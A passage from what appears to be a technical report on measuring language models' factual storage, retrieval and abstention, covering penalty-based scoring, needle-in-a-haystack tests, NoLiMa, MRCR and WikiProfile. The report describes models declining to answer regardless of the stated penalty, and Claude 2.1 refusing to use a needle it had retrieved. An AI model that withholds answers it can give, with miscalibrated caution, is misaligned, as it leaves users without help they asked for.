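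People move their criterion, but often not far enough. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which people had little or no useful memory and one kind of error was especially serious. They could have avoided that error by nearly always giving the safe response. In the first experiment, they still made it at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after every trial. In the second, they performed about the same when the error cost them money as when it didn't. The criterion can also shift without a change in payoffs. In *You shall not pass*, a study of how well people spot fake identity cards, changing how often fakes appeared moved the criterion but had no detectable effect on *d′*.

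### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

If a model applies the scoring rule to a steady estimate of its chance of being right, it should never answer a question that it declined when the penalty for wrong answers was lower. The number of questions it declines should therefore never fall as the penalty rises.

In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the four leading models appropriately declined more often as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.9. But all four scored below zero when wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Part of the rise in refusals may have come from the prompt, because at a threshold of 0 the models were instructed never to decline.

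*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) changed only the size of the deduction for a wrong answer in its prompts. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models declined to answer about as often whatever the deduction. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with deductions of up to 100 points, at which answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Its mathematics prompts offered "I don't know" even without a penalty, so the offer alone can't explain any difference between the conditions. Moon reports that the penalties had only a partial effect.

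A weak response to the penalty can be reasonable. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions without telling the models, and offered 4 points for a right answer against deductions of 0.5, 1 or 2. An instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the deduction did. However, under the stated rule, answering is worthwhile once confidence exceeds just 11%, 20% or 33% respectively, so a model that thought one of the options was right could reasonably have guessed at all three penalties.

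In his own experiment, Moon separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of naming a way to decline. He used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, from different stages of post-training. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds, either alone or with an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". He also tested other open models, including the last two in this table of refusal rates.

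| Model | Rule alone, *t* = 0.5 | Rule alone, *t* = 0.9 | With extra line, *t* = 0.5 | With extra line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. The 12 versions were already declining 93% of the time, so they had little room to decline more, but Phi-4 had plenty of room and hardly changed. Under the rule alone, the 12 versions declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule should produce. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one.

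When told never to decline, the 12 versions answered between 35% and 61% of a larger set of 1,000 questions correctly. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered only 9% of the 500 questions. They got 84% of those answers right, so their accuracy over all 500 was about 8%, which on its own would suggest that they knew almost nothing.

Moon also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't judge their own chances. He showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. So supplying the probability was not enough, although some models seemed to rely partly on their own opinion of the answer. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely adjusted their refusals when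 answering for themselves.

These models had 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, so some models may be able to follow a stated penalty. But a high refusal rate under a penalty is poor evidence that a model is following the penalty, because the instruction to abstain may have caused the refusals.

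An evaluator can apply the rule instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon had the models answer every question, then asked each model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "true". He used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimated chance of being right, and counted an answer only if the estimate exceeded *t*. The share of answers that counted fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models were given the extra line and decided for themselves, they answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The conversion has to suit the questions, though. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, so many wrong answers passed the 0.75 threshold that declining every question would have scored higher.

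## What do tests of retrieval from a long prompt measure?

A wrong answer is easiest to diagnose when the evaluator has put the fact in the prompt. Storage is then guaranteed (*s* = 1 in the accounting formula), so a wrong answer to a simple factual question must come from retrieval, expression or scoring.

This reasoning only works if the whole text reached the model. Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, and software may cut or summarise whatever doesn't fit. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes one such process, called compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work during a long session. If the summary leaves out the fact, *s* is 0 for that question. Evaluators therefore need to check the text the model received.

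### The needle in a haystack

Gregory Kamradt published the best-known test of this kind in 2023. His instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Needle In A Haystack*, are to hide a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), ask the model for it, and repeat the test with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths. This produces a grid of scores for the same needle and question. If a model answers correctly at 10,000 tokens and fails at 100,000, the evaluator can therefore rule out a badly worded question as the cause of the failure.

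In November 2023 Kamradt tested Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model with a context window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. The haystack was Paul Graham's essays about startups. The needle was a sentence stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Kamradt asked, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Claude often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

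Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, reports a rerun in which the only change was that Anthropic began Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. The score rose from 27% to 98%. The essays, the needle and the model's weights were the same, so the 27% was a very poor measure of the information Claude could find.

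Anthropic's explanation is that training Claude to avoid unsupported claims made it reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a line declaring May 23rd "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US spending bill. Claude mentioned the line but would not confirm that the holiday was real. This is good evidence for the explanation, because Claude had clearly retrieved the line.

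The company also asked about a sentence that belonged to one of the essays, and reports that Claude answered correctly wherever that essay appeared, even without the added words. But it also says that the added words raised Claude's accuracy on the same question to between 90% and 95%. These statements are hard to reconcile, which weakens the comparison between sentences that belonged in the text and sentences that did not.

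The added words may also have helped by making it harder for Claude to decline, which affects expression, and by directing it to look for a relevant sentence, which may affect retrieval. Anthropic did not report a run without the needle. In such a run, a model that has to start its reply this way might quote an irrelevant sentence, and a test that always contains a needle would not reveal this.

An out-of-place needle can make a test easier as well as harder. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve. The same needle may also lead the model to decline to answer. The paper avoids both problems by having readers of novels write pairs of nearly identical statements about the books, one true and one false. A model that accepts every statement gets one of each pair wrong.

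### Removing the shortcuts

Kamradt's question and needle both contain the words "thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can find the needle by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles that share almost no words with their questions. One needle is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and its question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer it, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

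The test therefore depends on the weights as well as the prompt. Modarressi and colleagues accounted for this by first measuring each model's score on short prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3%, so its weights evidently stored the connections. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, and most of the other models scored less than half as well as they had on short prompts. Long prompts lowered scores much less when the researchers restored the shared words. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word, such as "Dresden", made the task even harder.

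Small models show the same contrast between tests. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, another collection of long-prompt tests. As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's RULER score fell from 86.4% to 77.0%, while its NoLiMa score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. The paper's own method, which adjusts how the model encodes the positions of words, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. The needles were in the prompt with or without this method, so at least some of the failures were not caused by missing information. Another method, which compresses the prompt, lowered the score to 13.2%. Compression may delete the needle, leaving the model without the fact.

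Other tests hide several similar passages and ask for one of them. In OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the prompt is a long conversation in which the same kind of request recurs. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of asking for the second poem about tapirs. The model has to find the poems about tapirs and also keep track of their order. The table shows scores on the version with eight similar passages.

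| Model | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% (4,000 to 8,000 tokens) | 74.0% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |

The GPT-5.5 figures are OpenAI's, as reported by CodingFleet, a vendor's blog. AllThings.How took the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card, and the developer Simon Willison reported those for Astra. Most of these figures are AI companies' measurements of their own models. R&D World also warns that older MRCR scores are not comparable with newer ones because they come from easier versions of the test.

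Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on the retrieval test than the model it replaced, although Opus 4.7 did better on coding tests. Both models had the poems in their prompts, so Opus 4.7 cannot have lacked the information. CodingFleet attributes the fall to "calibration", but this is unconfirmed. If it means Opus 4.7 declined to answer more often when it was unsure, part of the fall would reflect a change in when the model answers rather than in what it can retrieve, and a count of its refusals would show how much.

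Astra scores near the maximum on MRCR, but it may not do as well on questions that share no words with the answer. NoLiMa tests such questions, but few results have been published for leading 2026 models. LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K* lists only one model, MiniCPM-SALA, with a self-reported score of 54.5%.

### When the model can quote the text but not use it

Longer prompts often make the task itself harder. A 2025 report by Chroma, a database company, gives the example of following links through a network described in the prompt. A longer prompt describes a larger network, which takes more work to follow, so a lower score could be due to either the prompt's length or the harder task.

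In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened prompts without changing the task. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, then put filler between them. To test retrieval, they asked the model to recite both parts word for word and counted a single wrong token as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as well as it did without the filler, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 points lower.

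The filler was at first Paul Graham's essays, which might have distracted the models. Replacing them with blank space generally helped, but accuracy still fell by at least 7 points with 30,000 blank tokens. The researchers then masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the information and the question, which stayed the same distance apart. The table gives accuracy with no gap and with a masked gap of 30,000 tokens, calculated from the published drops.

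| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Write a short program | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distraction cannot explain these falls. Distance between the information and the question cannot fully explain them either, because accuracy also fell by as much as 20 points when the researchers put the blank space before both. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too few examples of such distant positions in training. But an input with a long masked gap is very unlike ordinary text, so the table may overstate how much length reduces accuracy in normal use.

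The title's "perfect retrieval" is narrower than retrieval as defined in this report's first section. Du and colleagues asked for the recitation in a separate run, and a model that can quote a problem on request may still fail to draw on it when asked for a solution. Some failures came after retrieval. In one reply, after 25,000 blank tokens, the model worked out and wrote down that *x*2 was 100, then said that it couldn't answer because it did not have the value of *x*2. Problems that require several steps therefore add a stage that the accounting formula leaves out, in which the model works with what it has retrieved.

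The effect was smaller in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score did not fall on the addition task, but it fell by 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on MMLU. The researchers did not test whether the commercial models could recite the text, so these drops could include ordinary retrieval failures. The figures for Claude are unreliable because the table gives identical rows for two tasks.

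As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so shortening the prompt probably wasn't the only benefit. Like the words Anthropic added to Claude's reply, the method makes the model find the relevant text before answering, so it only works if the model can find that text.

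### Borrowing memory tests from psychology

Psychologists measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it, by asking people to repeat lists of digits or to remember words while doing something else. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave tests like these to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using 30 versions of the prompts to reduce format effects. The paper's human figures are rough estimates from earlier studies.

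| Task | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse order | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether each letter matches the one three back | 67–85% | 75% |

The first row compares people and models on different tasks. A person has to remember the digits after they disappear, while a model only has to copy them from its prompt. The models' much higher scores are therefore weak evidence of how much either can store.

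In the first two rows, Qwen2-7B repeated 50 digits perfectly but never reversed 15 correctly. The digits were in the prompt both times, so the failure must have come from the reversal. An evaluator who gave the model only the reversal task might conclude that it could not hold 15 digits.

De Langis and colleagues also tested whether models could ignore irrelevant information. The models saw a row of letters and had to answer yes or no according to the middle one. When the surrounding letters pointed to the other answer, the models were right only 40% to 60% of the time, about the same as guessing, whereas people are right at least 93% of the time. In a card-sorting task, the models had to infer a rule from feedback and notice when it changed. With the instructions given to people, most models scored close to 31%, about what picking one of the three rules at random would give, whereas healthy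 adults score about 77%. The models' low card-sorting scores may reflect a failure to retrieve the relevant feedback or to work out a rule from it. The scores do not show that the models had lost the feedback, because all of it was in the conversation.

Most of these models were from 2024, and the researchers ran the larger ones in a compressed form to save computing power. The scores may be out of date, but comparing tasks that need the same information is still a useful method.

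### Three controls

Three further runs can show what a long-prompt score means. Suppose the prompt is a long history of Manchester music that says Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the evaluator asks which band played its first gig there.

| Control | Change to the prompt | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Keep only the sentence about Oasis | The model cannot understand the question or answer acceptably |
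| Fact removed | Replace that sentence with an unrelated one of similar length | The model can answer without the fact |
| False fact | Change "Oasis" to "Blur" | A right answer came from the weights |

Success with the short prompt rules out problems with the question or the answer format, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, and shows that the model has any background knowledge it needs. A failure with the long prompt must then result from the added length or the surrounding text. If the model also fails with the short prompt, its long-prompt score is not evidence about the effect of length. When Anthropic had Claude write test questions, Claude struggled with some of them even in short contexts.

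A model can pass the short-prompt control without using the prompt, because it may have learned about Oasis in training. Claude also wrote questions with this problem, such as "What does the Department of Transportation do?" An evaluator can find such questions by removing the fact from the prompt and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The score without the fact estimates *g*. The evaluator replaces the fact with another sentence to keep the prompt the same length, and also has to remove any other passage that gives the answer away.

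Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly with short prompts, 80% with long ones, and 30% with the fact removed. Accuracy is 15 points lower with long prompts, but this understates the loss in retrieval if the model still answers 30% of the questions from its weights when it fails to use the prompt. Under that assumption, the exposure-control formula gives the share of questions on which the model uses the prompt as (0.95 − 0.30)/0.70, or 93%, for short prompts and (0.80 − 0.30)/0.70, or 71%, for long ones, a drop of about 21 points.

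The removal control gives only a rate for the whole set, while the false fact shows where a particular answer came from. If the altered history names Blur, a reply of "Blur" almost certainly came from the prompt, and "Oasis" probably came from the weights. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a related design, with NoLiMa texts of up to a million characters. One version contains a second needle that contradicts general knowledge. Models must also cite the sentences that support their answers, which gives the evaluator another way to check whether they used the text.

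A model may read the false sentence and reject it. Claude 2.1 did something similar when it rejected National Needle Hunting Day, and a reply of "Oasis" to the altered history could also be a deliberate correction. Asking what the text states, rather than what is true, makes such corrections less likely. The evaluator should also choose a plausible false answer and change every mention of the fact, because if both names appear in the history, the model may reasonably answer with the one it learned in training.

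## How can a test show that a fact is stored when the model cannot answer the question?

When the prompt doesn't contain a fact, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model has stored it. Tulving and Pearlstone got such evidence from their pupils by giving them a cue. Calderon and colleagues use a much stronger cue, the Wikipedia passage in which the fact probably appeared during pre-training. If the model can complete the passage but can't answer ordinary questions about the same fact, they conclude that it has stored the fact but failed to recall it.

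### Putting the passage back

The researchers define a fact as a statement that links a subject to an object, where the subject comes first in the source text. In their example, the subject is Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk club. The passage is the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before the object, so it ends with "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at".

Two tasks test whether the model has stored the fact. In the first, the model continues the passage, which ends in an unfinished sentence. Pre-training trained it to do this, but a model later trained to answer questions may continue differently, for example with "a small venue in the city centre". The second task therefore keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question about where Oasis played its first gig. The researchers turn thinking off for both tasks because a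 model that writes out its reasoning might work out a fact it has not stored.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the object: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where was Oasis's first show?" The other two are reversed and ask for the subject: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?" In each pair, the first question closely follows the source's wording and the second rephrases it. Multiple-choice versions of these four bring the total to ten questions per fact.

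Each model replies to every question eight times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labels each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or "other", a label that covers refusals and answers it can't verify. The grade for question *q* is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

For example, three correct replies, one incorrect reply and four of the other two kinds give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. (This *g*(*q*) is unrelated to *g* in the accounting formula.) A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5, so it needs at least five correct replies when all eight count. Refusals are excluded from the calculation, so they do not lower the grade as they would lower plain accuracy.

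The researchers say a model stores a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. They call storage "encoding" and combine the results into five profiles, as follows.

| Profile | Two tasks with the passage | Four questions, no thinking | Four questions, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both | Fails at least one | Fails at least one |
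| Recall failure | Passes at least one | Fails at least one | Fails at least one |
| Direct recall | Passes at least one | Passes all | Any result |
| Recall with thinking | Passes at least one | Fails at least one | Passes all |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both | Fails at least one | Passes all |

Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly and can say where the band first played, but names the wrong band when asked who started at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as recall with thinking if thinking corrects the answers to the reversed questions and the other answers stay right. Otherwise it counts as a recall failure, which post-training may not fix, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with memorised biographies. Each model failed both storage tasks but passed all four questions without thinking on fewer than 0.5% of facts, so the researchers gave this pattern no profile.

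### The facts and the models

Gemini 2.5 Pro also built most of the test, which the researchers call WikiProfile. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini pick out objects that a model could be asked to supply. It proposed 33,709 and kept 12,031 after further checks. The researchers reduced these to 5,000, balanced by topic and type of answer. Gemini then wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for alternative answers. A fact was dropped if any of its questions was rejected. The largest loss, 31.5% of the facts that reached that stage, came from checking that the direct and reversed questions made a valid pair and that neither was trivial.

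The final set has 2,150 facts. The researchers asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI all ten questions about each fact, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million replies. Another grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 replies, so the choice of grader probably made little difference.

Faulty questions are a bigger concern. The researchers inspected 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 of them. They then checked 50 facts on which three of the four models had been wrong and found three more errors. Any remaining faults will mostly look like recall failures, because one bad question out of four can make a model fail the whole fact, while a model needs to pass only one of the two storage tasks.

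### How much the models stored and recalled

The table gives results for two models that were among the strongest when the paper appeared in February 2026, and for Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models from Google. All columns are percentages of the tested facts except the last, which is calculated from the others.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled | Direct recall as a share of stored facts |
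|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored but could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts, according to the paper's results section and Calderon and colleagues' summary for Google's research blog. The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but 26–34% is the better range to quote because the detailed results are 25.8% and 33.7%. Even with thinking, the two models could not recall 11–12% of the facts.

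Larger Gemma 3 models were better at both storing facts and recalling them. Among stored facts, direct recall rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. The researchers conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access, because the facts a model stored but could not recall directly rose from about 13% of all facts to 40%. But a model can fail to recall only a fact it has stored, and the smallest model had stored very few.

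### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues tested whether obscure facts are missing or just hard to recall by comparing facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 stored 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 77.8% of the popular facts it had stored, but 52.9% of the rare ones it had stored. The gap was about 8 points for storage and 25 for recall, and the researchers conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is recalling them.

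For every rare fact that GPT-5 had not stored, there were more than four that it had stored but could not recall directly. It is less clear that popularity affects recall more than storage. GPT-5 failed to store 1.6% of popular facts and 9.3% of rare ones, a nearly sixfold difference. Among the facts it had stored, it failed to recall 22.2% of the popular ones and 47.1% of the rare ones, only about a twofold difference. The storage gap between popular and rare facts looks small in percentage points partly because both storage scores are close to 100%. Gemma 3 12B's scores were well below 100%, and its gap was slightly larger for storage (24.6 points) than for recall (22.5 points).

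Even the "rare" facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers probably include in pre-training. The high storage scores may not extend to facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a technical manual.

### Reversed questions

When the researchers reversed the questions, models did worse on the open version but usually not on the multiple-choice version. The table gives the percentage of stored facts for which a model answering without thinking passed both wordings.

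| Model | Open, direct | Open, reversed | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.6 | 62.8 | 78.8 | 84.1 |

In nine of the 13 models, the reversed multiple-choice questions were easier than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The storage tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so counting only stored facts could favour the direct questions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with all the facts, and separately for each type of answer, and found the same pattern.

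The drop on open questions is far smaller than the fall to almost zero that Berglund and colleagues found with invented facts. The order of a Wikipedia passage is only a rough guide to how a real fact appeared in the model's training data, since other pages may state it in the reverse order.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence because the options can help a model answer correctly even if it hasn't stored the fact. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The answer is Love and Money, but one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. Eliminating it raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third.

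Answer options can also clarify a vague question. Another reversed question asks whose activities the FBI tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Panthers organization. GPT-5 mini, with thinking, replied "The Black Panther Party", but the reference answer is the activist Fred Hampton. A list of four people would have made it clear that the answer was a person. The grader marked this reply partly correct, which excluded it from the calculation, but similar misunderstandings could lower scores on other open questions.

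Even without such help, a model may need only a loose association to recognise an answer, as in Lampinen and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmark. Giving the models the WikiProfile options without the questions would reveal some of these shortcuts. Using wrong options that are as strongly linked to the subject as the correct answer would test for the others.

### What thinking recovered

Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The calculated figures are 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 are not trained this way, so the researchers told them to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 recovered 34% and Gemma 3 27B recovered 21%.

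Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It cut GPT-5's gap between popular and rare facts from 24.9 to 14.5 points, and its gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 to 2 points.

It helped much less with facts that a model had not stored. The recovery rate for these facts was 5–20% according to the paper's text, but 5–15% according to a figure caption and the blog. The wider range fits the detailed results better, because GPT-5 mini recovered about 19%. These rates can be based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro recovered about six of the roughly 40 facts it had not stored.

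Some of the apparent recovery may be luck, because the run with thinking gives the model a second attempt. A model that answers one of the four questions correctly about half the time could fail it in the first run and pass it in the second, with or without thinking. The researchers acknowledge that some facts went from known to not known when they turned thinking on. They still counted those facts as known, so the totals use the better of two runs for each fact. A second run without thinking would show how many facts a model recovers by chance.

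### One success against four

The requirements for storage and knowledge are very different. Storage takes one success in two tasks, while knowledge takes four in four. This difference could produce a gap even if the passage did not help at all. As an illustration, suppose that all six items are equally hard and that a model passes each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its scores would be

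storage = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

knowledge = 0.9⁴ = 66%

The model would appear to have a serious recall problem, although it does equally well with and without the passage. GPT-5's real scores, 95% and 62%, are fairly close to these.

The paper's breakdown of errors shows that a model's answers to real questions about the same fact are not independent. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for 38.2% of all facts. Of these facts, it failed only direct questions for 24%, only reversed questions for 46%, and questions in both directions for 30%. It therefore failed in both directions for 11.5% of all facts, about twice the 6% expected if failures in the two directions were independent. Because failures cluster, the illustration exaggerates the effect of requiring four passes.

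The same breakdown allows a fairer comparison of storage and recall. If GPT-5 had failures in both directions for 11.5% of facts, it passed both wordings in at least one direction for the other 88.5%. The storage rule counts success on either task. If the recall rule similarly counted success in either direction, GPT-5's recall score would be at least 88.5%, and the gap between storage and recall would fall from 33.5 points to at most 7. Gemini 3 Pro's gap would fall from about 26 points to at most 5.

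This rule is too generous for predicting how often a model will answer a user, who normally asks one question in one form. The average failure rate on a single question is more useful. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had stored. The published results therefore put its average failure rate per direct question between 8.5%, if it never failed both questions for the same fact, and 17%, if it always failed both when it failed one. For reversed questions, the range is 13% to 26%.

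| Model | Stored facts on which it failed at least one of the four questions | Average failure rate on a single question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 11–22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 8–16% |

Roughly 40% to 70% of the reported shortfall in recall comes from requiring a model to pass all four questions. The rest is still substantial, but how much of it the missing passage explains depends on how often models also fail a single storage task. The best comparison is between the storage question and the matching direct question, because they differ mainly in whether the passage comes first.

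The lenient storage rule seems to have had less effect on the results. When the researchers raised the pass mark to 0.99, so that a single incorrect reply meant failure, GPT-5 still passed at least one storage task for about 91% of facts and Gemini 3 Pro for about 95%. Lucky replies therefore can't account for much of the storage score. The higher pass mark affected recall scores more, reducing the share of facts recalled directly from 62% to 47% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 53% for Gemini 3 Pro.

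### Why wording seemed not to matter

Calderon and colleagues also compared scores on questions worded close to the source with scores on more naturally worded ones. They ran 104 tests, covering four pairs of questions in 13 models, with and without thinking. None showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

Neither style of wording was clearly easier on average, but a model may still have passed different facts under each. In Hua and colleagues' study, individual answers similarly changed while the averages stayed steady. The correction for 104 tests was also strict, so by a rough calculation, the tests could have missed a 4-point difference in a single model if they treated the two sets of answers as separate samples.

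### Could the passage give the answer away?

A passage that helps a model recall a fact may also help it guess. At the end of the Oasis passage, the model has read that the band formed in Manchester in 1991 and must complete a sentence that clearly needs a venue. A model that had stored the names of Manchester's clubs but nothing about the band's first gig might well guess the Boardwalk. If this was its most likely guess, it could give the same answer in most of its eight replies, so asking eight times would not reveal that it was guessing.

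As precautions, the researchers turned thinking off in the storage tasks and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject objects that the passage made obvious, such as the country in a sentence stating that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa. Further prompts checked the objects that Gemini had selected. Both the selection and the checks rely on a model's judgment of what is guessable, which can be wrong. The instructions list the fungus that causes Panama disease, *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense*, as an excellent choice, although the passage has already called the disease "Fusarium wilt".

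The results suggest that most answers were not obvious from the passage. Gemma 3 1B had the same passages as the other models and passed a storage task for only 14.3% of the facts. But GPT-5 may still have guessed some answers, because it has much more background knowledge.

The exposure-control formula shows how much guessing would matter. If GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it had not stored, its true storage rate would be (0.953 − 0.5)/0.5, or 91%. If it could guess 80% of them, the rate would be 77%, so it would still have stored most of these facts. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more sensitive to guessing. If GPT-5 could guess half of the unstored facts in both groups, the storage gap between them would double, from about 8 points to 15.

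An evaluator could measure the guessing rate with facts that became public too late to be in the model's training text. One WikiProfile question is about where the owner of a fossil called Apex lent it in December 2024. The answer is the American Museum of Natural History, which is also a reasonable guess for any famous fossil. A model whose training text ended before the loan was announced can't have stored the answer, so a correct completion would be a guess. With about 200 such facts, the evaluator could estimate the guessing rate to within 7 percentage points. The evaluator would have to match them to the older facts by topic and type of answer, because a museum is easier to guess than a date.

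A second control uses the facts already in the test. The evaluator replaces Oasis with an invented band, removes the members' names and any other details that identify the real one, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. If the model still completes it with the Boardwalk, its success on the original passage is poor evidence that it stored where Oasis first played.

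## Can storage be measured without relying on the model's answers?

Even a cue as strong as the source passage reveals a stored fact only if the model then writes it, so researchers have looked for evidence that depends less on the model's answers. Some examine the numbers the network computes while it processes a question. Others retrain the model briefly and check which facts it can produce again, or train it on random data and measure how much it retains.

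### Reading the internal states

As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes new hidden states for each text, while its weights stay the same. A researcher can record the hidden states for many examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about correctness, regardless of what the model writes.

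Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) used a probe to look for facts that models store but don't express. They asked three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about 1,700 questions on whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model. They added the correct answer from their dataset when the model had not produced it in the same wording, which happened on 64% of questions.

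They then scored every answer and formed all the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. Their measure of knowledge is

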